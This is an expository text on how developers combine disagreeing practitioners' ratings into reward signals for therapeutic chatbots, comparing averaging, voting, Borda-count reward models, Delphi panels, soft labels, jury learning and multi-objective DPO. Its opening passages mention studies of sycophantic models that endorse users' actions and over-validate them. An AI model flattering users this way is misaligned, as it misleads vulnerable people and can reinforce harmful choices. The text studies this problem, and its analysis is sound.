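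A therapist can tell the woman that her anger at her sister makes sense without telling her that the message is a good idea. Nock defended validating a person's experience, whereas the sycophantic models that Cheng and colleagues studied endorsed people's actions. People who disagree about validation may therefore have different responses in mind, and the easiest way to find out is to show them the same response.

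Even trained practitioners may judge the same response differently. In *What Users Cannot See*, two annotators with counselling training agreed well on whether a response soothed the user (kappa 0.80) and fairly well on whether it reframed the problem (0.69). Kappa was lower, at 0.40, for whether it endorsed the user's view. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 0.04 to 0.64, so the annotators may have agreed reasonably well or hardly at all.

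Nock and Lunbeck could also hold different beliefs about whether validation from a chatbot works. A therapist may validate a client for six sessions so that she will listen to a challenge in the seventh, and the client spends the rest of each week with people who contradict her. A chatbot is available all night and may never challenge the user. Someone who expects its validation to work anyway will rate the response higher than someone who doesn't. Nock and Lunbeck might also differ in values, for example over whether a lonely person should have comfort that does nothing to change her situation.

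The VERA-MH rubric counts appropriate validation as best practice and gives its worst rating to a chatbot that "over-validates" in ways that may cause or reinforce harm. Lunbeck and Nock could probably both accept that rule and still disagree about whether the validation in a particular response was appropriate or excessive.

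## Combining several judgements into one label

Ten practitioners can read the same history, explain their reasons to one another and still disagree about the sister case, but the developer needs something to train on. Researchers use "aggregation" to mean any rule that turns several judgements into one label or score. Jafari and colleagues call this rule a policy choice because it determines which errors a model makes and who bears the risk of those errors. Papers often treat it as a routine detail and describe it in a single line.

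### Three rules, three labels

Suppose the ten practitioners score both responses from -5 (very harmful) to +5 (very helpful). All ten give Response B, the question, a 0. Six give Response A, the message, a +2. The other four give it a -3, because they expect the woman to regret sending it.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average score | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| More practitioners in favour | 6 | 4 | A |
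| Better worst score | -3 | 0 | B |

The scores are the same in every row, so the practitioners' expertise can't settle which label is right. The developer has to weigh a moderate benefit that most practitioners foresee against a larger harm that a minority foresee.

Averaging is easiest to defend when practitioners disagree about a fact. If each is equally likely to be right about what the message would do, the message has a 60% chance of doing 2 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 3 points of harm, so its expected benefit is zero. But this only works if a point means the same to everyone. If the four cautious practitioners disliked extreme scores and wrote -2 instead of -3, A would win by 0.4. A practitioner who knows the rule can also exaggerate her score to get her way. The developer could rescale everyone's scores to the same spread, but that would also erase the difference between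 a rater who sees serious danger and one who is mildly annoyed.

Majority voting doesn't require raters to share a common scale. It works well if raters err independently and each is right more often than not. For example, if nine raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time. But on questions that mislead them, where each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. Majority voting also ignores how strongly raters feel, so a response that five of the nine slightly prefer wins even if the other four strongly object to it.

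Choosing the response whose lowest score is higher protects the woman from the worst result that any practitioner foresees, but it gives every rater a veto. If ten raters each independently object by mistake to one harmless response in 20, about 40% of harmless responses will draw at least one objection. Requiring two objections lowers that to about 9%. Some unnecessary caution may be acceptable in conversations about suicide, but if the developer applied the rule to every family quarrel, the model would seldom do what people ask.

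Most preference data record which response a rater chose but not how strongly they preferred it, which rules out two of these options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that applies social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to this problem. It describes proofs that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can be enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. A developer who wants to protect a minority with strong objections therefore has to plan for this before collecting the data.

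### What more raters buy

More raters make an average more repeatable, so a developer faced with a tie may be tempted to hire more practitioners. The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier to separate therapists' skill from luck, gives the increase in repeatability.

The single-rater figures below come from Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists.

| Raters | All eight qualities together | Boundaries and disclaimers |
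|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Researchers usually call an ICC of 0.75 or more excellent. To reach 0.75, a developer would need about 9 psychiatrists for the qualities together and about 32 for boundaries. If each psychiatrist spends five minutes on a response and earns $60 an hour, each response would cost about $45 for the qualities together or $160 for boundaries. Without the differences in strictness described earlier, 6 to 12 psychiatrists would be enough for boundaries.

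A high ICC here means that a second panel from the same pool would produce much the same averages, but those averages could still be wrong. A large panel with equal numbers of psychiatrists like each of these three would give an average boundaries score of about 3.16, and one in which half the members resembled the strictest would give about 2.91. Hiring more people makes either average more stable, but it doesn't help the developer decide which mix to recruit. If everyone in the pool shares a mistaken belief about what helps, a panel of 32 will repeat the mistake more consistently than a smaller panel would.

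Jafari and colleagues suggest measuring agreement separately for each quality and using ordinary averages only where agreement is adequate. If "adequate" means an ICC of at least 0.60, which researchers usually call good, no quality in their study would qualify. The three psychiatrists' averaged ratings had an ICC of only 0.556 on the quality they agreed about most.

### Dropping contested pairs

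Another way to handle disagreement is to discard the answers or pairs that show it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) did this with a general-purpose dataset from the chip company Nvidia. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, and they could not call two decent responses a draw. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. They excluded 10% of the pairs because even those three answers were more than two points apart, and 22% because the average rounded to zero.

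Chance-corrected agreement, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements most, rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 and then 0.878. Part of this rise is automatic, because removing disagreements raises agreement. The procedure makes sense for a programming question, where an annotator who disagrees with all the others has probably missed something, but it has an odd effect in the sister case.

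Suppose 60% of all practitioners think A is better and the rest think B is much better. If the developer hires three of them, the procedure drops the pair unless all three agree, so it drops the pair 72% of the time. If the developer hires five, at least three will always give the same answer. The procedure then keeps three matching answers, ignores the others and records a clear win, as if everyone had agreed. A wins 68% of the time and B wins 32% of the time. Nobody chose the number of raters with these effects in mind.

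The model will still have to answer requests like the woman's, and it will generalize from the pairs where practitioners agreed.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

If some raters are better than others, their judgements should presumably count for more. The difficulty is that nobody has an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records, where several observers may record the same patient's answer differently. Their method estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates together. For pairs of responses it works like this:

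1. For each pair, take the share of raters who chose A as a first estimate of the probability that A is truly better.
2. For each rater, use these probabilities to estimate how often she chooses A when A is better and how often she chooses it when B is better.
3. Recalculate the probability for each pair, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

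In the simplest version, each rater has a single accuracy p, and her vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 - p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one rater of the first kind outvotes five of the second. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters have their own systematic biases, and reports that it beats majority voting when raters make different kinds of mistakes.

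The method assumes that every pair has a true label. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, it also assumes that raters' answers are independent of one another given that label. Practitioners who share an outlook violate this second assumption because they disagree with the majority on the same pairs.

Suppose the ten practitioners judge 100 pairs and all agree on 70. The other 30 resemble the sister case, and on each of them the same six practitioners choose one response and the same four choose the other. After the first round, the simple version of the method estimates that the six are right 88% of the time and the four 82% of the time. It then treats the six matching votes on each contested pair as six separate pieces of evidence, and calculates a 99.7% probability that the majority is right. Its final accuracy estimates are nearly 100% for the six and 70% for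 the four.

A rater who read 40 of the pairs properly and tossed a coin for the other 60 would also score about 70%. The method can't distinguish her from the four practitioners, who may have read every word and answered each contested pair on principle. A developer can tell them apart by checking whether the four practitioners dissented on the same pairs, which four coin-tossers would seldom do. *NUTMEG* (2025) automates this kind of check by allowing for groups of raters with different views. Its simulations show that standard accuracy models can lead a developer to blame poor raters when good raters disagree systematically. *NUTMEG*'s own estimates get worse as careless rating increases, and some items may have too few minority raters for it to work well.

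The consequences are worse if the developer excludes raters with low scores. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that such filtering distorts the spread of labels in a dataset. One of the methods it examines assumes that a rater either guesses or gives the correct label, so it treats careful dissent as guessing. If the developer in the example dropped the four raters with the lowest scores, the remaining six would agree about everything, and their agreement would make the dataset look excellent.

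*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined minority labels in two datasets of online text, one of them about sexism, and judged most of the labels to be reasonable. Many of the errors came from missed sarcasm. The researchers made these judgements themselves, with a language model's help, and the text was not therapeutic. Dissenters are sometimes careless, but the result is still a reason to read a sample of their choices before giving them less weight.

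A later model called GLAD would penalize the four practitioners less for dissenting. It gives each rater an ability, α, and each item an easiness, β, and predicts that the rater will be right with probability 1/(1 + exp(-αβ)). When β is near zero, everyone is right about half the time, so dissent barely lowers a rater's estimated ability. The contested pairs would probably count as hard. But GLAD still treats each pair as having a right answer, which the practitioners may be disputing.

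### Questions with known answers

Dawid and Skene infer accuracy from agreement. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that tests accuracy directly. Experts answer a mix of questions the organiser wants answered and questions whose answers the organiser knows. For each quantity, they give a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert earns a high weight if her ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

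Cooke's method could help with the counsellor and the psychologist who disagreed about how many regretted messages a question would prevent. The counsellor expected 20 in 100 cases and the psychologist 5, and both would choose B if the figure were above 10. A simple average of 12.5 favours B. But suppose both also give a range for the number of clients who dropped out of each of ten published trials, and the psychologist's ranges contain the true number in nine trials and the counsellor's in only four. Cooke's method would then move the combined estimate close to 5, and the label would change to A.

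The test questions in Cooke's method have to resemble the real ones, because someone who knows dropout rates may know little about sisters. The method also can't settle the disagreement between the counsellor and the chaplain, who made the same prediction but had different values, because even a perfect forecasting record would give the chaplain no extra authority on values.

### The rule inside the reward model

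A developer can avoid all these rules by training a reward model on every practitioner's choice. Training then combines their views by its own rule, because the reward model must give each response a single score and has no information about who made which choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the rule is to rank responses by their Borda count, provided there is enough data and the model is free to give any response any score. A response's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other responses.

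Training with the Bradley-Terry formula adjusts each response's score until the model predicts that the response will win as often, on average, as it did. The model predicts more wins for responses with higher scores, so the order of the scores must match the order of the average wins.

This can overturn a majority. Suppose the developer adds Response D, which declines to write the message and suggests seeing a counsellor. From best to worst, the six practitioners who like A rank the responses A, B, D, and the other four rank them B, D, A.

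| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to D by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Response B | 4 of 10 | | 10 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Response D | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | | 0.2 |

A beats each of the others by six to four, but B has the highest Borda count. The scores that best fit these choices put B about 0.3 ahead of A, so the reward model predicts that only 42% of practitioners would choose A over B, although 60% did. A would have won without Response D, so including D in the data changes what the model learns to do, even though nobody thinks D is the best response.

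The six practitioners could prevent this by falsely claiming to prefer D to B, which would lower B's Borda count to 0.4 and make A win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport in this way. A psychiatrist paid by the hour probably wouldn't, but an organisation that supplies raters and cares about the outcome might.

If the developer first reduces each comparison to its majority winner, the rule changes again. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model then ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins both of its comparisons and comes first, so this seemingly routine step changes the label from B to A.

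Supporters of the Borda count like it because it favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Critics say it rewards bland ones. Both could be right about advice on family quarrels. A response that no practitioner strongly dislikes is a sensible default when advising a stranger, but it may also be a few sympathetic sentences that don't help.

Near-copies of a response also distort Borda counts. A language model asked for many responses will write some of them several times in slightly different words. If the data contained ten versions of D, B's Borda count would rise from 0.7 to about 0.95, because B would beat each version, while A's would stay at 0.6. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though the developer has to decide which responses count as close.

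### When pooling choices works

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case where pooling is harmless. If the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every response, a reward model ranks responses by the raters' average opinion of them. Standard training therefore works fairly well when practitioners make occasional mistakes, but less well when they differ in outlook, because those differences favour some kinds of response over others.

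One of their examples is a chatbot for students applying to college. Most users who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, although the information would help poorer students a great deal and barely inconvenience the rest. The choices record which response each user preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices alone.

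The researchers also used a real dataset from Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful response in one half and the less harmful response in the other. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, and the one trained on the helpfulness data did so for 52.4%. The combined model did so for 25.1%, a compromise that nobody had chosen. A developer who pools the choices of safety-first and engagement-first psychiatrists without recording who made them could get a similar result.

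### Disagreements that no score can represent

Suppose practitioners compare A and B with Response E, which drafts the message and advises the woman to wait a day before sending it. Three of them, each with a different clinical outlook, might rank the responses like this:

| What the practitioner puts first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | A | B | E |
| Safety | B | E | A |
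| Cultural context | E | A | B |

The rankings are invented, but each is easy to defend. The engagement-first practitioner thinks advice to wait will sound like a lecture. The safety-first practitioner wants to find out what happened before anyone writes anything. The third thinks that waiting a day would let the woman talk to her relatives and that a chatbot shouldn't pry into a family's affairs.

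Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to E, and two prefer E to A. To agree with all these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above E, and E above A, which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry formula fits the choices best by giving all three responses the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair split two to one. Equal scores don't push the language model towards any of the three responses, so the one it was already most likely to write will stay the most likely.

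Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. It is unclear how common such cycles are among practitioners. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the pool of raters grows, but this presumably requires very many responses to compare. If a large panel ranked only three responses at random, a cycle would appear about 9% of the time. Practitioners' rankings are also far from random, so cycles among a few sensible responses may well be rare.

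One way to handle a cycle is to stop looking for a single winner. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model whose responses, on average, win at least half of their comparisons against those of any alternative model. In the cycle above, such a model would give each of the three responses a third of the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) matches the method to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. A lottery treats the practitioners evenly, but it can give a user the worst response for her situation. The method also does not protect minorities in general. In the earlier example with Response D, A beat both rivals by six to four, so Nash learning would produce A every time.

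Real reward models also can't score each response independently. They score all responses with the same set of weights, so a change that improves the fit for one pair can worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one response below another even when every rater preferred the first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method that violates both unanimous and majority preferences less often than the usual one. So far it works only for reward models that add up weighted features.

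### Agreement by procedure

Adjudication is an alternative to a formula, in which a senior practitioner settles disputes or the raters discuss each one until they agree. This works well when someone has overlooked something, such as a line in which the woman says that her sister has threatened her. When the raters have different outlooks, the label will mostly reflect the adjudicator's. If either the psychiatrist who wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI or the one who accepted a referral had adjudicated the boundaries scores, the dataset would have been consistent, but the other psychiatrist would have rejected it.

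The Delphi method is meant to limit the influence of senior or forceful people. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. Experts answer a set of questions privately, then see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may change their own answers. They usually go through two or three rounds.

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, later adapted the idea for medicine as the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. A panel of about nine clinicians reads a summary of the research, and each member privately rates a treatment for many precisely described patients. The scale runs from 1, where the harms clearly outweigh the benefits, to 9, where the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. The panel then meets to discuss the ratings, and the members rate everything again. The moderator doesn't press them to agree.

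This method records when a panel fails to agree. If at least three members of a panel of this size rate a treatment from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9, the treatment is classed as uncertain, whatever the median is. Suppose six of the ten practitioners give Response A an 8 and four give it a 2. The median is 8 and a majority vote would favour A, but this method labels it uncertain. The patients are also described precisely, which gives practitioners much of the context they would otherwise have to imagine.

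Jafari and colleagues worry that discussion produces conformity, and a simple calculation shows how easily it could. Suppose the ten practitioners see only the group's average score for A, which is 0, and each moves halfway towards it. The six go from +2 to +1, and the four go from -3 to -1.5. The gap between them has halved, so any measure of their disagreement will look better. But nobody has learned anything about the woman, and the average is still 0.

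Discussion can also change minds for better reasons. A practitioner who had imagined a sudden quarrel might hear that people often write such messages after years of failed attempts to make peace. Most of the disagreement among Chen and Zhang's raters remained after discussion, which at least suggests that people don't simply give in.

A developer could measure conformity and persuasion separately by splitting a panel after the first round and showing one half only the average scores and the other half only the written reasons. If the half that saw only scores converged as much as the other half, most of the convergence would be conformity. If the half that saw reasons converged more, and its members could say which reason changed their minds, the developer would have better grounds to trust the agreement.

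### The moral graph

In all the procedures so far, people try to agree on a response or a treatment. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), instead ask people to compare the values behind their answers. The researchers think averaging values would lose what people learn over a lifetime, so they look for the values that people move towards as they become wiser.

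Each participant started from a hard question put to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account, and turned the result into a short card describing the participant's value. It then wrote stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's, and other participants said whether that person had become wiser. The person counted as wiser only if the new value clarified what really mattered about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that situation.

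If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. Together, the arrows form a moral graph. The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to an arrow from a value that many people had moved towards.

The researchers tried this with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored. When participants saw where their own value was placed, 89% thought its place was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

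Participants who had considered an abortion expressed "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The method may therefore be able to identify expertise from lived experience that a majority vote would miss, without anyone choosing the experts in advance. The evidence is tentative because it comes from one value on one question.

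In the sister case, the practitioners who chose A might say they pay attention to whether the woman has already made up her mind. Those who chose B might pay attention to what she could regret. Someone might then suggest a value that combines the two, such as helping her write something she will still stand by in a year. If both groups judged that value wiser, the developer could look for a response that serves it, perhaps a draft with one question attached, without either group having to concede to the other. If they judged one value wiser for a recent quarrel and another for an old one, the graph could record both.

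The method has a serious weakness, which Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge in part. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the stories themselves may have persuaded participants. A fair test would show some participants the same change in reverse. If they also judged the person to have become wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than anyone's wisdom. Each arrow also depends on a majority vote, so this method, too, can discard the minority's judgement.

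The researchers add a caution that applies to every procedure in which practitioners agree on what they would do. They asked people which values they would use themselves, but the best role for an AI in a therapeutic setting may differ from a therapist's. A panel of counsellors might agree unanimously that it is wisest to say little and let the woman talk. A counsellor can do that because she will notice if the silence becomes uncomfortable, whereas a chatbot cannot tell whether the woman is thinking or has gone to write the message herself.

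## Training a model on the disagreement itself

Averaging, voting and discussion all produce one label for the sister case. A developer can instead keep the six-to-four split in the data and train on it. Depending on the method, the data show how many practitioners preferred each response, how far apart their opinions were, who held which opinion, or what each was trying to achieve. But the model still has to send the woman one reply, so somebody has to choose between A and B later, often without noticing.

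### Soft labels

A soft label records the split between raters. For the sister case, the developer stores 0.6 for A instead of "A won", which has the same effect on training as including all ten choices. The reward model can therefore learn the split exactly, but the language model may still magnify it. In the earlier calculation, DPO with β at 0.1 turned the split into odds of 58 to 1. With β at 1, the odds would stay at 1.5 to 1, and the woman would get the message 60% of the time. But β applies to every pair in the data, and a high value keeps the model close to its reference copy, so preserving the split over the sister would also make the model learn less from pairs on which all ten practitioners agreed.

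*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR in 2026) presents MENTAT, a dataset with soft labels made from clinicians' judgements. It has 203 questions about everyday psychiatric work in the United States, each with five answer options. Clinicians wrote and checked all the questions and answers without help from a language model. Most questions have one correct answer, but 57 have several plausible ones. These 57 concern triage, such as whether to admit someone against their will, and documentation, such as how to bill for a visit.

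Eight clinicians rated each answer to the ambiguous questions on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers noted which of each two answers a clinician had rated higher, then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra numbers for each clinician:

P(she prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1/(1 + exp(-(c + k(s1 - s2))))

Here s1 and s2 are the scores of the two answers. The slope, k, is high for a clinician who separates good answers sharply from bad ones, and the offset, c, accounts for other habits, such as how she breaks ties. Both keep one person's habits from distorting the scores. The researchers then dropped k and c and converted the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

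The researchers kept every question, however low the agreement, because they wanted to capture disagreement, whereas PsyCoPref's filter removed items with low agreement. However, a single clinician then decided which answers fell outside reasonable disagreement because they were plainly wrong, such as an incorrect billing code, and the researchers set the probabilities of those answers to zero. If the five probabilities were 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 and the clinician ruled out the last two answers, the others would rise to 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18.

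The eight clinicians gave 657 sets of ratings, or about 11.5 per question, so some of them must have rated the same question more than once. A soft label based on eleven ratings may therefore come from only a few people. But the repeats could show how often clinicians contradict themselves, which few datasets can show.

In tests by Lamparth and colleagues, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 91% on the diagnosis questions and 92% on treatment, but only 48% on triage and 46% on documentation. The researchers conclude that models struggle with ambiguity. The models are now old, and the scoring counted only one answer per question as correct. Given the probabilities above, a clinician picked at random would prefer the top answer less than half the time, so a single clinician might also score about 48%. Comparing a model's probabilities with the clinicians' would be fairer, as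 the researchers suggest, but these aren't available for most commercial models.

MENTAT is meant for testing, and 57 questions, many of them about paperwork, are far too few to train a model to advise people. But it shows that clinicians' uncertainty can be recorded at modest cost.

### Scores with a spread

A soft label of 0.6 could mean that everyone was nearly indifferent or that people felt strongly on opposite sides. A reward model can distinguish these cases if it predicts a spread of scores for each response, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models gave similar rewards whether or not people had agreed about a pair, while models that predicted a mean and a variance could identify the responses that divided people.

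In the earlier example, six practitioners gave response A +2, four gave it -3, and all ten gave response B 0. Both responses average 0, but a model that predicts the spread of scores as well as the average also learns that the standard deviation is 2.4 for A and 0 for B.

The developer then has to decide how much the spread in scores should count, because training pushes the language model towards a single number. One option is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean. A falls to -2.4, B stays at 0, and the woman gets the question. If seven practitioners liked A and three didn't, A's mean would be 0.5 and its standard deviation 2.3. B would still score higher unless the developer subtracted less than about a fifth of the standard deviation.

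This penalty is flawed because it lowers a response's score for enthusiasm as much as for alarm. Suppose six practitioners give 0 to Response C, the draft with a question attached, and four give it +5. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2.4, so it scores -0.4, below B, although nobody thinks it is worse than B. A developer worried about harm should penalise only the low end of the spread, for example by comparing the scores that the most critical tenth of practitioners would give. By that measure, A gets -3 and B and C tie at 0, and C's higher mean can break the tie.

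### Predicting each rater

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a developer who has to act on a disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do. They kept each person's ratings separate and trained a model to predict how each person would rate something new. The developer then chooses a jury, and the jurors' predicted ratings decide the label.

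The data were 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The raters also stated their gender, race, politics and a few other characteristics. The model works much like a film recommendation service, combining the text of a comment with what it has learned about the rater's groups and about the individual rater. On comments outside the training data, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version that used only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so the groups accounted for about a third of the improvement and individual differences for the rest.

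A developer might ask for a jury of twelve with six women. The software fills the seats with randomly chosen people who fit, averages the ratings it predicts they would give, repeats this with many juries and reports the median. The developer can also vary the composition by comment, such as by adding women when the topic is women's issues. The juries that content moderators designed changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

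Suppose a developer did this with practitioners, and the predicted ratings put A 3 points below B for each juror with a safety-first outlook and 2 points above B for everyone else. On a jury of twelve, A would lead by an average of a third of a point if four jurors were safety-first, but B would lead by a twelfth of a point if five were. The software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Here it would find that changing one seat is enough, which is useful to know before describing the label as expert opinion.

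The developer also has to choose how to combine the jurors' scores. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a formula with one adjustable setting. At 0 it gives the plain average, and higher settings give more weight to the least satisfied jurors. Suppose seven jurors out of ten like A and three don't. The formula needs positive scores, and adding 6 to each score gives A seven 8s and three 3s and gives B ten 6s. B then gets 6 at every setting, while A gets 6.25 at a setting of 0.5 and wins, but gets 5.96 at a setting of 1 and loses. A psychiatrist's clinical training doesn't determine which setting is correct.

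Jury learning may not work as well for advice as for toxic comments. The model could learn about each person partly because it had thousands of others to compare them with, and no panel of practitioners is that large. A smaller panel could partly compensate if each member rated many more responses. Having sixty practitioners judge 500 pairs each would cost $150,000, at five minutes a pair and $60 an hour. It is also uncomfortable to attribute an opinion about a suicidal user's conversation to a psychologist who has never read it.

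### Separate rewards for separate goals

Practitioners may disagree about the sister case because they want different things for the woman. A developer can ask them about each goal separately, train a reward model for each, and decide afterwards how much weight to give each one. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, the UCLA study in which clinicians agreed so little about which reply was better overall, used this approach with the priorities of people who had lived experience.

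The researchers surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years, including 124 UCLA students. Participants ranked five qualities of care: empathy, active listening, support for self-motivated change, trust and rapport, and respect for autonomy. Most (62.7%) ranked empathy first, but their average importance ratings for all five fell between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5, so they valued the other four nearly as much. The researchers added safety themselves because they considered it essential to any therapy. Participants weren't asked to rank it, so the survey doesn't show that people value empathy more than safety.

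The researchers created written profiles of 150 of the people surveyed, and GPT-5 played each one as a simulated patient, judging the model's responses in that person's place. Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote five responses to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. For each post, 50 simulated patients ranked the five responses on each quality. A response gained 10 points for each first place and lost 10 for each last place, and the responses with the most and fewest points became a training pair.

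The main training method is called multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). In the simplest version, with two goals, it works like this:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs chosen for safety.
2. Train the language model with DPO on the pairs chosen for empathy.
3. For each of these pairs, adjust the loss according to how much safer or less safe the more empathetic response is.

Write g for the lead that the language model gives the more empathetic response, measured in DPO's scores, and m for that response's lead in safety, which is negative if it is less safe. The weights wE and wS say how much empathy and safety count, and they add up to 1. The loss is

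loss = -ln(1/(1 + exp(-x))), where x = (g - wS × m)/wE

Ordinary DPO would use g in place of x. If e is the response's lead on empathy alone, training pushes x towards e, which means that

g = wE × e + wS × m

The trained lead is therefore a weighted average of the leads on the two goals. Suppose A leads by 1 on empathy, because it takes the woman's decision seriously, and B leads by 2 on safety. With equal weights, g is 0.5 × 1 - 0.5 × 2 = -0.5, so B is preferred. If empathy counts three times as much as safety, g is 0.75 × 1 - 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, so A is preferred. If β is 0.1 and the model started out equally likely to write either response, it would give the woman B, the question, over 99% of the time with the first weights and A, the message, 92% of the time with the second. In a case like this, changing the weights can almost completely reverse which response the model gives.

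To compare the methods, 50 simulated patients not used in training judged the models' responses to another 600 posts. Each figure below is the share of comparisons a model won, averaged over six opponents, including the untrained Mistral model and GPT-4o.

| Training | Win rate on empathy | Win rate on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
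| Both goals in one combined DPO loss | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Two separately trained models, merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitating the most empathetic responses | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Adding safety to the training lowered the empathy score by 16 points and raised the safety score by nearly 15. A safety score of 47.8% means that the simulated patients found the model's responses less safe than the opponents' slightly more often than not. It doesn't measure how many responses were dangerous. Training on empathy alone didn't seem to make the model less safe, since the untrained model ranked below it, but other methods improved safety more.

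The UCLA researchers then trained a model on all five qualities from the survey plus safety. It won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, while a model trained on general principles of good conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, won 56.9%. But the six-goal model's advantage in safety over the untrained model shrank to 52.3% against 46.8%, which was not statistically significant. When the only goals were empathy and safety, the trained model had won 69.8% of its direct comparisons with the untrained one. The researchers attribute the drop to spreading the training pressure over more goals. If all six goals had equal weight in the formula, safety's share would fall from a half to a sixth.

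The researchers describe safety as non-negotiable and claim that including it in the reward prevents a model from pleasing patients at the expense of safety. A weighted average can't guarantee this. If A's lead on empathy were 5 instead of 1, A would beat B at equal weights despite being less safe. A developer who considers safety non-negotiable should first discard every response below a minimum level of safety and use the other goals only to rank the rest.

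The evidence for the tradeoff between empathy and safety also comes entirely from GPT-5, which supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The six clinicians preferred the model trained on all the goals to the untrained one on every quality, and two groups of crowd workers gave consistent results. But no human rater compared the model trained only on empathy with the one trained on empathy and safety.

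MODPO also keeps only the disagreement between goals, which have separate rewards. The points system had already merged the 50 simulated patients' preferences into one ranking for each goal. Someone who ranks autonomy first gets the same model as someone who ranks empathy first, unless the developer trains another model with different weights on the goals.

### Labels that carry an outlook

Jafari and colleagues think developers should record the outlook behind each judgement. They make four proposals:

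1. Measure agreement separately for each quality, and use ordinary averages only where it is adequate.
2. Ask practitioners to declare their clinical outlook before they rate anything, and store it with their ratings.
3. Treat strong disagreement as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review.
4. Where the setting is known, give more weight to practitioners whose outlook suits it.

Measuring agreement separately for each quality is easy and sensible, but it needs more data than Jafari and colleagues had. They say that the psychiatrists agreed meaningfully more about actionability than about empathy. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two ICCs overlap (0.205 to 0.345 for actionability and 0.158 to 0.252 for empathy), so the order is far from certain. A developer who relied on this evidence to average the ratings for one quality and not the other might be responding to chance.

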